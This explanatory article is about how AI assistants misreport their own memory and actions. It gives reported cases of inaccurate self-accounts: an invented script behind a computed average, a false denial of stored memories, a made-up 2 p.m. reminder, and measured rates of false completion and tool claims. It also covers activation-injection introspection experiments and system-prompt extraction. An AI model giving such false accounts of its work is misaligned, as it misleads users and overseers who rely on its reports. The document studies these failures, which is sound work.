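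Suppose a user pastes in 200 delivery times and asks for the average. The model notes in its working that it has no tool for running code, makes an estimate and replies "37.4 minutes". The user then asks how it calculated that. The context no longer includes the working, only the delivery times, a precise-looking figure and a question that presupposes a calculation. It would be accurate for the assistant to say that it no longer has access to its method. But people who report an average to one decimal place have usually calculated it, so "I ran a short script" is a more natural continuation. If the user asks where the script ran, the model now has an invented script to explain, just as it had an imaginary conversation to continue in the cases with no memory store.

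Discarded reasoning can't be the whole explanation. A model can claim to have run code in the same reply that gives the result, while its reasoning is still in context. It also doesn't need a record of its earlier work to avoid claiming that it owns a laptop. Discarded reasoning is a more convincing explanation for the justifications that followed, because each new question required details that the model could no longer look up.

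### The same models with and without their earlier reasoning

Transluce's tests could not isolate the effect of discarding the reasoning. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) isolated it in other models. In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and shows where each correctly guessed letter belongs. A reasoning model acting as host may well choose a word in its reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after the reply, so the model has to respond to the next guess without access to the word.

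The researchers prove that this can't work reliably. If the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses K, for example, the host must say yes if it chose "cake" and no if it chose "game". But the model receives the same text in both cases, so even with added randomness, its probability of saying yes is the same for both words. It can't be 100% for "cake" and 0% for "game".

The proof assumes that the host might have chosen either word. A model that always chose "cake" after reading the same opening could stay consistent by working the word out again at each turn, but the experiments suggest that real models rarely manage this.

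Baldelli and colleagues let each game run for four turns and then split the conversation into several copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they took five words that all fitted the board and asked, one at a time, whether each was the secret word. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed, reject the other four and not have given the word away earlier. They ran a similar test in which the model played a patient with a secret illness, as practice for a medical student. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 50 conversations that passed.

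| Model and game | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept | Private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Hangman | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Hangman | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B, Hangman | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B, Hangman | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, patient | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, patient | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B, patient | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B, patient | 14% | 82% | 56% |

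In Hangman, keeping the reasoning raised the success rate from near zero to more than 80% of games, with no change to the model itself. This is strong evidence that the missing text causes much of the inconsistency. In the patient game, the gain was smaller for some models and almost absent for Qwen3-32B. That model tended to name its illness openly, which counts as a failure even if it remembers the illness perfectly.

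In the last column, the software has the model rewrite a short set of private notes after each turn and puts them back in the context for the next turn. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space the full reasoning needed.

Ordinary memory software did not help. With Mem0 and three similar systems, the models passed between 0% and 14% of Hangman games. These systems store information from the conversation, which never included the secret word. An assistant can therefore have a complete record of what it said to a user and still be unable to report a decision it never stated.

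Models without their earlier reasoning failed in different ways. The smaller GPT-OSS model usually rejected all five candidates. The larger one often confirmed several words in Hangman, but in the patient game it tended to reject everything, like the smaller model. A medical student practising with the larger model could name the right illness and be told the answer was wrong. Neither the student nor a teacher reading the transcript would have an obvious reason to suspect the assistant.

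Baldelli and colleagues also documented the failure in three commercial products: ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3 and Claude with Sonnet 4.5. So models more capable than the early o3 still had the problem around the end of 2025. The scored tests covered only the four open models, and all three companies have released newer models since. To host a game of Hangman, a current assistant first needs software that keeps its reasoning, or some private notes, from one turn to the next.

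### Words put in the model's mouth

Later replies can draw on the model's earlier internal computations as well as the text. As a model processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses when processing the words that follow. The activations can encode more than the word itself, including what the model was about to write next. If a model can use this information later, it has some access to its earlier "intentions" even if they never appeared in the text.

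In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested Claude models' accounts of their own earlier answers. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. In place of the model's reply, he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

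A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out what it would have said, and notice that "bread" is unlikely. Or it could check its activations from just before the reply and find no sign of "bread". To distinguish these, Lindsey changed the activations but not the text. He recorded the model's activations when a user asked it about bread, subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, and added the difference to the activations for the original sentence. This left a trace of bread in the model's activations from before the inserted answer.

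After this change, the model often accepted "bread" as its own choice. It also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example it gave the explanation confidently. In another it started to explain but then backed away, apparently because the explanation was too strange.

Several checks support the idea that the model was consulting its earlier state. Adding the trace of a random other word did not have the same effect, so the trace had to match the inserted word. Adding the trace of bread later, while the model processed the question about whether it had meant the word, did not work either. Lindsey also checked that models could still copy out the original sentence under this alteration, which makes it less likely that they had misread it as being about bread.

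Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and an inserted word, and measured how far the alteration reduced the share of replies that called the word an accident. The reduction was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and smaller in many of the other models. He graphs the reductions but doesn't state a success rate. The study's figure of about 20% comes from a different test, in which Opus 4 and 4.1 had to detect and name a concept added to their activations. He stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that the models still usually fail.

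The experiment gives evidence that the model has some real access to its earlier states, because changing only the state changed the answer. But it also produced a false account of the past. Once the trace was inserted, the model claimed to have chosen "bread" and explained the choice, though it had never chosen the word. A fluent explanation of an earlier reply is therefore weak evidence that the model had the stated reason at the time.

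### Replications and objections in 2026

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar mechanism in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They paired questions, such as a request to think of any food and a request to describe haggis. The model answered one question from each pair and then judged whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Before it judged, the researchers replaced the internal state stored for the user's question with the state from the paired question.

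When the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers swapped in the state from the haggis question, it wrongly judged that someone had inserted the start of its answer. The researchers could produce this error in all eight subjects they tried, although the timing of the swap mattered in some. They could also cause the opposite error. In five subjects, the model usually recognised an inserted opening, assigning that judgment a probability of 56% to 99%. When the researchers supplied a matching state, the probability fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth.

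The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. This suggests that the model compares the answer with its stored state only when someone asks. The study usefully extends the earlier work to a model from another company, but it is not a fully independent replication because Lindsey worked on both studies.

G. and Lindsey's results also complicate the account of twenty questions. When they asked the model 50 times to think of a food, its choices were much more concentrated than those of the same model before its training as an assistant. They conclude that the trained model settles on a topic before it writes the first word. An assistant asked to think of something may therefore strongly favor one answer, even if it hasn't written anything down. But that preference doesn't necessarily guide its later answers. In the number game,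 seven models answered no to every number, including 7.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often newer models recognise inserted words when their activations have not been tampered with. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions that went against its preferences, and it never disowned its own words.

The main objection to this kind of experiment is that an alteration can change a model's answer without the model consulting its earlier state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes this problem, which Morris and Plunkett called "causal bypassing" in 2025. In the bread experiment, the added activations might make bread seem a relevant topic, so that the inserted word looks less odd and the model stops calling it an accident. The model would then be judging whether the word fits, without finding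 any earlier intention. The checks with random words and later timing make this less likely but don't rule it out.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the separate test of added concepts in large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify what it was. When they guessed wrong, they confabulated answers, favouring common, concrete words such as "apple", and they produced these guesses sooner than correct ones. If the same holds for questions about earlier replies, an assistant could correctly deny writing a sentence but still misidentify where it came from.

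The wording of the prompt also matters greatly. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added a concept to the stored state of an open Qwen model and later asked whether they had done so. By default, the additions had almost no effect on the answers. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier state, the model identified 39.9% of the additions, with 0.8% false alarms. A model can therefore deny an addition even when it has information about it that it is able to use. But a prompt can also encourage false claims. When a poetic text replaced the explanation, the probability of a yes was 47% even when the researchers had added nothing.

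## Denying memories that are present

An assistant sometimes replies "I have no memory of previous conversations" while notes from those conversations are in its context. The model can use the notes just by reading them, without access to its own internal states. Proving the reply false requires a copy of everything the model received, which users don't normally have.

### The denial of 22 August 2026

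One developer did have such a copy. She runs a personal assistant on an outside provider's language model and wrote the surrounding software herself. For each call to the model, the software searches a database of earlier conversations and copies matching passages into the context, in a block called "relevant memories". It also supplies a document of rules, and at set times it calls the model without a message from her. The system has been running since November 2025 and stores every call with its full context.

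On 16 August 2026 the developer told the assistant, in Italian, that she had finished a course on technical AI safety run by BlueDot Impact. On the evening of 22 August she asked it to remember that she had been selected for the course and had completed it, and added, "I don't know if you knew that". The assistant replied that it hadn't known. It said it had no memory of conversations before that session, so it was learning everything she told it for the first time.

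Her sentence of 16 August was in the context of that call, which the software made at 21:03. The field containing the memory block was 5,713 characters long, and the block included whole messages from earlier conversations, labeled by speaker and channel. The sentence had also been in the block at 20:48 and 20:58, so the model received it in three consecutive calls and produced the denial in the third. The reply was therefore wrong both about the course and about whether the assistant had any record of earlier conversations.

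Twenty hours later, in one of the scheduled calls, the same assistant remarked without being asked that something was in its retrieved memories and that the two of them had discussed it before. The model could evidently recognise a block in this format as a record of past conversations, at least sometimes.

### One denial in 88 calls

The developer then searched her log for phrases that deny remembering. The search found two matches among the 88 calls in which the memory block contained something. She read both and found that one was a false alarm, which leaves one denial in 88 calls, or 1.1%.

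A single event leaves a great deal of uncertainty about the underlying rate. If each call has the same probability p of producing a denial, the chance of at least one denial in 88 calls is

1 − (1 − p)^88

This falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.03%. The chance of no more than one denial is

(1 − p)^88 + 88p(1 − p)^87

This falls to 2.5% when p is about 6%. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0.03% to 6%, or about one call in 3,500 to one in 16.

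The count is a minimum, because the search could find only phrasings the developer had thought of. A reply such as "Congratulations, that's news to me" would deny the stored fact without using any of the usual words about memory. She read the two matches but not the other 86 calls, and she did not estimate what share of denials her search would catch. If it caught half, the expected total would be two denials, or 2.3% of the 88 calls.

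The way the case came to light, by contrast, inflates the rate. She started counting because she had already noticed a denial, so the count could not have been zero, whereas a log picked at random might well contain none. The rate also covers all 88 calls, though most messages presumably gave the assistant no reason to mention its memory. Denials could be far more common than 1.1% among messages that end with something like "I don't know if you knew that".

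She has asked other developers to search their own logs and to report how many calls they checked, even if they find no denials. Zero denials in 300 calls would indicate, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 1%, while zero in ten calls would only indicate a rate below 26%.

### Four explanations

The model may have overlooked the sentence. The memory block was at the end of a long context, after an evening of dense conversation. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a study of whether personal assistants keep track of what they and the user have agreed, found that models often fail to use text they have. When the full history was in the context, the evidence for the right action was recoverable in 71% of the errors. These errors were not denials of memory, so the finding supports this explanation only indirectly.

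The model could easily have missed one sentence about a course, so an oversight could explain "I didn't know." An oversight is a weaker explanation for the claim that it had no record of any earlier conversation, because the model would also have had to miss the labelled messages around that sentence.

Alternatively, the model may have read the notes but not counted them as its own memory. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) draws a similar distinction, using the term "theatrical memory" for cases in which an assistant seems to remember only because software has put text back into its context. A model that drew this distinction could read all the notes and still reply that it had no memory. But the distinction doesn't excuse "I didn't know", because the notes contained the fact whether or not they count as memory. This explanation also fits poorly with the scheduled call the next day,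 when the model treated its notes as a record of earlier discussions.

The denial may also have been a stock sentence. Assistants have long given this answer, as in the 2023–24 logs, where one told a user that each interaction was "stateless". The developer also invited it by closing with "I don't know if you knew that", to which "I didn't know" is a polite response. The model wrote those words first, which naturally led to an explanation, and then gave the usual one, that it can't recall earlier sessions.

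If the model was using a stock sentence, that would explain both halves of the reply and why similar denials are absent from calls that did not invite one. This is probably the best of the four explanations, though it partly depends on the first, because a model that had made full use of the notes would have been less likely to start with "I didn't know".

The developer's last hypothesis is that the system had a reason to conceal what it knew. That morning, her software had recorded a refusal that never happened, and the assistant had accepted the record as its own memory until she corrected it. Between 20:00 and 20:18, she accidentally sent the assistant three draft messages for a study, each announcing the suspension of its opt-out mechanism. The assistant objected to all three and pointed out that they were inconsistent. She explained the error at 20:27, and they talked about other things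 for about half an hour before she mentioned the course.

These events are no more evidence of concealment than of inattention. They could have given the assistant a motive to conceal its memories, and the developer does not feel able to rule that out, but they also produced a long, crowded context, in which a model is more likely to overlook something. It is also hard to see what the denial could have hidden, since the developer had just stated the fact herself, the assistant had made its earlier objections openly, and it raised its memories unprompted the next day.

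### Moving the block and renaming it

The developer proposes two changes that could show whether the model overlooks the notes or reads them but does not count them as remembering. The first is to move the memory block, for example from the end of the context to the beginning. If the model overlooked the text because of its position, the number of denials should change. The second is to leave the block in place but rename it, for example from "relevant memories" to "facts about the user". If the model reads the notes but does not count them as remembering, renaming the block should change its answer, while moving it should make little difference.

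Because the log contains the full context, she could resend the 21:03 call hundreds of times in four versions: the original, one with the block moved, one with it renamed, and one with both changes. If the original produced denials 4% of the time and a changed version 1%, she would need a little over 400 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The denial rate for this call may be much higher than the rate for the whole log, in which case fewer runs would be enough.

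She doesn't yet have a design that separates the effects of the two changes. Moving the block also gives it new neighbours, and a model may mistake notes that follow the rules document for more rules. Renaming the block can make it more noticeable as well as change what it seems to be. A follow-up question that avoids the word "memory" would help. If the assistant denies having any memory but correctly answers "Which courses have I finished?", it has read the notes but misclassified them. If it fails both questions, it more likely overlooked them. Removing "I don't know if you knew that" from the message would test the stock sentence in the same way.

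There is some evidence that the description attached to a text can matter more than the text's presence. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, models had to tell settled matters from mere proposals. Without written reasoning, they scored 0.06 when given the raw history and 0.04 when given the relevant content directly. When they were given the status of that content instead, they scored 0.43, or 0.73 with reasoning. Because the task was different, the result does not carry over directly to memory blocks, but it makes the renaming experiment worth running.

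### Why contradiction rates leave these denials out

The nearest published figures come from Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long artificial conversations, excluding unanswerable questions. They combined three ways of storing the conversations (raw passages, extracted facts and summaries) with three ways of searching them. In each of the nine configurations, the model received the five highest-ranked entries.

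A language-model judge then sorted the wrong answers into three groups. The figures are percentages of all questions, across the nine configurations.

| Type of failure | What happened | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The entries did not contain enough to answer | 11.4–46.3% |
| Utilization | At least one relevant entry was there, but the answer was wrong | 3.9–8.1% |
| Hallucination | The answer directly contradicted the entries | 0.4–1.4% |

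The developer's 1.1% falls inside the range in the last row, but the agreement means little. Her interval contains that whole range and is several times as wide, and the two figures measure different things. Yuan and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer that contradicts the content of the retrieved memories, such as "April" when the entry has "March". "I have no memory of previous conversations" is false because entries exist, but it does not contradict any individual entry, and the judge was not instructed to look for this kind of error.

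If GPT-5-mini had denied having any memory when a relevant entry was present, the judge should have classed the answer as a utilization failure, a category that also includes faulty reasoning and muddled dates. The number of utilization failures is therefore a rough upper limit on such denials in this test. The true number could be higher, because human annotators who checked 200 wrong answers found 39 utilization failures, 16 of which the judge had classed as retrieval failures. A denial followed by the right answer ("I don't have access to past chats, but she adopted the dog in March") would also probably have counted as correct and not been classified.

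The model also had little opportunity to deny having memories in this test. The prompt stated that it had access to memory entries from past sessions, and the questions were about two other people's conversations. None asked what the assistant itself remembered or whether it had spoken with the user before.

A test of denials would need questions about the assistant's own record, such as "Have I told you about my course?", posed both with and without the relevant notes in the context. If the notes were always present, an assistant that always claimed to remember would get a perfect score, just as a program that always refuses to answer does when every question is unanswerable.

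### Denials that used to be true

A model's statement about its memory can become false even if the model doesn't change. ChatGPT could truthfully tell subscribers with no saved notes "I can't use anything from our earlier chats" until April 2025, when OpenAI let it draw on past chats. The same denial then became false, unless the subscriber had switched memory off.

Training can lead an assistant to keep denying that it has memory after it gains one. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, an archive of the instructions the company gives Claude in its apps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reliable knowledge only up to the end of January 2025. The company released the model that September, a month after Claude gained the ability to search past chats. Most of the model's training text about Claude's memory must therefore have described a product that had none.

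Newer models have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives May 2026 as the end of that model's reliable knowledge, but Anthropic redesigned Claude's memory that July, so a model that relied on its training could describe only the older design.

A product change can also make a denial true. If a detail was lost when Anthropic moved users to the new memory, Claude's statement "I have no note of that" would have been false in June but accurate in August. Anthropic acknowledged that some users might find that Claude had forgotten something, and until 9 September 2026 they could export the old memory and paste the missing part back in.

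### Claude's instructions about past chats

Companies can use the system prompt to correct a model's outdated information about the product, but the prompt can go out of date too. Anthropic's prompts of 31 July and 5 August 2025 included the statement that Claude "does not retain information across chats". Anthropic released chat search on 11 August. From then on, a model that repeated the statement to a user with chat search would have misled that user.

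Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, points out that the archive of Claude's instructions omits the tool descriptions, including those for searching past chats. Outsiders know these descriptions only from texts extracted by getting the model to print its own instructions. Willison, for example, asked Claude for an exact copy. Extracted texts are unofficial and may contain copying errors. They are also hard to check against the archive, because the current version of Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt, which the company uses in only some chats.

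Adversa AI's *Original Claude System Prompt*, an extracted text dated 6 February 2026 in its opening lines, instructs Claude to ignore earlier instructions that "Claude doesn't have access to previous conversations". If the text is genuine, Anthropic was correcting a denial that it had once written into the prompt or that the model still tended to produce. The second possibility is somewhat more likely, because the published prompt for Sonnet 4.5 had already dropped the sentence about retaining nothing.

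The extracted text also lists signs that a user is assuming shared history, such as "you suggested", "my project" without further explanation, and "the bug" when no bug has come up in the current chat. Like "let's go on from yesterday", these phrases presuppose an earlier conversation, and here they are cues to search. Claude must use at least one of the search tools before saying that it sees no previous conversation.

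The table compares the published and extracted instructions with the memory features that Claude had at the time.

| Date and status of the text | Instruction about memory | Features at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024, published | Tell dissatisfied users that Claude cannot retain or learn from the conversation | None across chats |
| 5 August 2025, published | Claude retains nothing across chats | None across chats; search began on 11 August |
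| 29 September 2025, published | Neither statement appears | Search on some paid plans; summaries for Team and Enterprise |
| 6 February 2026, extracted | Ignore statements that Claude lacks access; never claim a lack of memory | Search and summaries on paid plans |
| 16 April 2026, published | Look for a suitable tool before denying access to memory or past chats | Summaries for free users too |
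| 9 November 2026, published | Lists chat search and memory as features that users can switch on or off | Separate entries instead of summaries |

The February wording, "Never claim lack of memory", is too strong if taken literally. A user may refer to a conversation that never took place, or to one that the search can't reach, and the accurate reply is then that the search found nothing. Under the extracted text, Claude should continue with whatever context it has when a search returns nothing, though it may tell the user when results are irrelevant. A model that continues without admitting that it has no memory of the conversation could invent one.

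Anthropic's published rule of April 2026 is better because it requires Claude to check before denying access. By then, the software no longer showed the model every tool at the start of a chat. The model had to call a function named "tool_search" to find the rest, so it could see no memory tool among the visible ones and wrongly conclude that it had no access. Under the rule, Claude may say it lacks access only after this search finds no matching tool. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), an extracted text from the same month, has a similar rule in different words, which lends the extraction some credibility.

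Even after finding a search tool, Claude still has to use it, and an empty result covers only the chats the tool can search. Inside a project, for example, the search tools described in Adversa AI's text cover only that project's conversations. If a search there finds nothing, Claude may be wrong to say "we have never discussed this", but it can accurately say "I found nothing in the chats I can search".

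Other developers have tried to change how the model describes itself. The prompt for *AUGUSTUS* (2025), a research system with a memory of its user, says that older AI models had no persistent memory, that newer models "like yourself" do, and that the core notes are always in the context. These instructions address two of the explanations for the August denial by telling the model where the notes are and that they count as memory. The discussion of remedies covers how well such instructions work.

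The developer of the August case studied a related conflict in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. She placed a record in the context next to rules that either agreed with it or contradicted it. In an exploratory run, the record made the answer it supported more likely in 273 of 300 items. But it reversed the model's answer only when this shift was larger than the model's existing preference for the opposite answer. A memory block might fail to overcome a habitual denial for the same reason: its notes make "yes, you told me" more likely, but not likely enough. Her experiment did not include denials of memory, so this is a conjecture.

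### True of the model, false of the assistant

On 22 August, the sentence "I have no memory of conversations before this session" was true only if "I" meant the model alone rather than the assistant. In that sense, it is true of every model with fixed weights, so users learn nothing from it about the product they are using.

The rest of the reply is false in either sense. The fact was in the text the model received, so the model was not learning about the course from her new message. A reader who agrees with *The Narrative Continuity Test* that inserted notes are not real remembering can accept the middle of the reply, but not "I didn't know" or the claim to be learning everything only now.

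Models are unreliable when they describe their own workings, but an accurate answer here did not require a definition of memory. The answer "My notes from 16 August mention that you finished the course" would have been true of both the model and the assistant, and the developer could have checked it against her log.

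## Promising to remember or forget without doing so

When a user writes "I've moved to Lyon, please remember that", the model has to write a reply and some software has to change the memory store. Replying "I'll remember that" or "I've forgotten it" does not by itself save or delete anything. The user normally sees only the reply, which can sound equally sure whether or not the store changed.

### How a note reached the next conversation in 2024

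ChatGPT's first memory feature is the simplest example of a correct save. To save the move to Lyon, the model would send a note to the bio tool and confirm the save to the user. The software would then store the note and add it to the context of later conversations.

Any of these steps can fail without changing the confirmation. The model may confirm the save without ever writing to the tool. People usually answer "I will" when asked to remember something, so a model is likely to give that reply whether or not it calls the tool. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) tested agents that had to store facts before the facts dropped out of their context. In five runs with five facts each, GPT-5.5 ended up with 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 facts, although the store kept every note it received. *Memory in the Loop* attributes the variation to which facts the model saved.

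The software can also lose a note that the model wrote correctly. In earlier runs of the same experiment, a bug gave different notes the same identifier and destroyed 47% of the writes. If the tool returns no error, the model has no sign that the save failed and will probably confirm it as usual.

Even a stored note helps only when the software puts it into the context. In 2024 OpenAI announced separate memories for "GPTs", customised versions of ChatGPT, and warned that users might need to repeat details to each one. Under that design, after one GPT said "I'll remember that", the detail could be available in that GPT's later chats but missing from another's.

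In September 2024 OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice, which is better evidence that something was saved than the model's reply. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, includes a screenshot from January 2026 in which a user wrote only "I prefer work life balance." The app displayed "Updated saved memory" above a reply promising to keep the preference in mind. The model could have written the same promise without saving anything, so a user who sees the promise but no notice has good reason to check the list of saved notes.

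In some products, the model takes no part in saving memories. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) distinguishes assistants like ChatGPT, where the model calls a memory tool, from those where a separate program such as Mem0 monitors the conversation and decides what to store. In the second kind, "I'll remember that" is a prediction about what the program will store, and the program's decision may never be reported to the model. The voice assistant in *Jarvis* (2026) avoids this problem by announcing a save only after the software has confirmed it.

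### Instructions for users with memory switched off

A user who has switched memory off can still ask ChatGPT to remember something. *System Prompt of ChatGPT*, a web page that collects instructions extracted from the product, includes a text dated 3 October 2024 for this case. According to this text, the bio tool is disabled and the model should not send it any messages. If the user explicitly asks the model to remember something, it should politely direct them to the settings page to turn memory on.

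The text is unofficial, but the same page's February 2024 entry describes the working tool in exactly the words Willison extracted that month, which makes the collection more credible. OpenAI apparently did not rely on the tool's absence alone to stop the model from promising to save information.

The instruction covers only explicit requests to remember something. If a user mentions in passing that they are vegetarian, the model can still reply "I'll keep that in mind", which is true only until the conversation ends. The instruction also doesn't cover requests to forget something.

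### A reminder for two in the afternoon

In a WildChat conversation from 2023–24, a user asked the assistant to "remind me to call Mr [name] in 2 days". The assistant replied that it had set a reminder for 2 p.m. that day and would remind the user then. O'Brien and colleagues count this among seven conversations in which users seemed to expect the assistant to have access to their device, in this case to a calendar or reminder app, though they consider the exact meaning ambiguous.

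The chat page had no calendar, no tools and no way to contact the user. The reply was false because no reminder existed and none would arrive in two days. The assistant also made up the time of day, which makes the reply more convincing because real calendar entries usually include a time. The user might discover the error only after missing the call.

A model produces text only when software calls it. To keep a promise about a later time, the product needs a scheduler that calls the model or sends a message then. The personal assistant that denied its memories in August 2026 had a scheduler, but the WildChat page did not. An assistant that offers to work on a report in the background and return in an hour also needs software that continues the work after the reply.

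### How often assistants claim work they have not done

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured false claims of background work in real ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, three of which are relevant here. The table gives the number of cases per 100,000 replies.

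| Misbehaviour | Definition | GPT-5.2, December 2025 to January 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims background work | Says it is working in the background when it is not | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned or invents results from one | 65.0 | 206.8 |

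GPT-5.4 claimed to do work in the background in about one reply in 12,000, roughly half as often as GPT-5.2. But false claims about tools more than tripled, so the newer model was not generally more accurate about its own actions.

The denominator in the rate of 8.3 cases per 100,000 replies includes replies to users who wanted nothing done later. If one message in 1,000 asked for later work, and all the false claims came in reply to those messages, the assistant would have made a false claim in 8.3% of its replies to them. Williams and colleagues don't report how common such requests are.

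None of the 20 categories is specific to memory. Saying "I've saved that" without calling the memory tool would probably count as misrepresenting work completion, a category that includes unfinished essays and unanswered questions. The sample also excludes temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files.

The study's main purpose was to predict these rates before a model's release. The researchers cut off conversations with GPT-5.2 after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. This method predicted 12.1 claims of background work per 100,000 replies and 198.2 false claims about tools, close to the real figure of 206.8. A company could also use it to look for false claims about saved memories, but the simulation would have to reproduce the memory tool accurately, because most of the largest errors in the study came from differences between the simulated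 and real environments.

The rate of false success reports is far higher when researchers count only tasks that the system failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer service tasks. The share in which the agent reported success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The share was 45% in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The paper treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis, because only one of the three domains allowed it. If the hypothesis is right, false claims about saving a note may be relatively common, since the user has to open the settings to check.

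A program can often catch these claims by comparing them with the agent's tool records, which are already in its context, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Companies have started to track the problem in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to the same paper, Anthropic's cards for Claude 5 include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in coding.

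### Asking an assistant to forget

In five of the WildChat conversations, users seemed to be trying to reset the session, usually by typing the command "clear". In one case the assistant replied "Understood!" and offered further help. In another, after the user wrote "clear this page", it suggested a Python function for clearing output. O'Brien and colleagues found no case where the assistant explained that the command did not exist. The users continued the conversation, typically with a new task, and some may have believed that the assistant no longer had the earlier messages.

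In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) tested how three products handled deletion in August 2026. A user asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to forget a fact they had shared, but it reappeared in the next interaction. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the fact was gone from the "Saved memories" list and the assistant said it would not retain it. Copilot then referred to the fact again because the chat history still contained it. Deleting the saved memory did not fulfill the promise, which was about the fact itself.

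The test of Gemini 3.6 Flash shows another way a fact can remain available to a model after deletion, although the test involved no false promise. A user mentioned living in Paris, asked a few questions about the area, and later deleted the part of the conversation that named the city. The remaining replies advised against swimming in the Seine and recommended the Louvre. When the user asked for help with a job application that required a preferred city, Gemini wrote Paris. The conversation took place outside France, so Gemini probably did not get the answer from the user's actual location.

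These are single demonstrations, and they don't show how often deletion fails. Ohrimenko reported them to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

### Deleting a chat, a note and a summary

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it advised users who wanted the assistant to forget something to "just tell it". At the time, only saved notes carried over between conversations, so deleting the note was enough to keep a fact out of later ones. That stopped being enough in April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on past chats. The same fact may now be in a note, several chats, the memory summary, an uploaded file and a connected email account, and the user has to remove it from each.

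The table shows what the main controls do, based on OpenAI's help page on memory and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| What the user does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat, from view at once and normally from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Notes saved from the chat, and files saved separately |
| Archives a chat | Nothing | The chat, until the user deletes it |
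| Deletes a saved note | The note, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Every chat that mentions the fact |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, but ChatGPT should bring the fact up less often | The original source |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats |
| Turns off the use of chat history | Information derived from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and the saved notes |

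OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer than 30 days for security or legal reasons, or if it has already unlinked the chat from the user's account. It may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days, although the chat never appears in the user's history.

Deleted information can also come back. If a user deletes ChatGPT's memories but keeps the chats, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats when the user later turns memory back on. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved fact to delete both the note and the chat in which they first shared it, and then to clear the fact from any other source.

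If an assistant deletes a saved note but the chat where the user shared the fact remains, "I've deleted that" can mislead the user into thinking the fact is gone. A more accurate reply would be "I deleted the saved note, but the chat where you told me is still in your history."

### Tracing a fact through later replies

Deleting the right chat removes the user's message and the assistant's replies, but also everything else in the conversation. Ohrimenko looked for a way to delete one fact and keep the rest. As the Gemini example shows, this requires finding both the messages that state the fact and the replies it influenced.

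Her definition is strict. If the model had message m in its context when it wrote a reply, that reply depends on m. So does any later reply that the model wrote with a dependent reply in its context. The set of messages to delete is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ written with m in its context

In one of her examples, message 1 of an eight-message conversation is "I live in Paris", and the even-numbered messages are the assistant's replies. The software includes message 1 in the context for replies 2, 4 and 8 but not for reply 6. Deleting message 1 therefore also deletes replies 2, 4 and 8, but not reply 6. In an ordinary chat, the model receives the whole conversation every time, so all four replies would have to be deleted.

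Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, limits the damage by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new one. It records which messages the model received for each reply. When the user asks for a deletion, the software finds the matching messages, follows the records to every reply that depends on them, and deletes them all. By default, it also doesn't store the request, since "forget that I live in Paris" contains the fact to be deleted.

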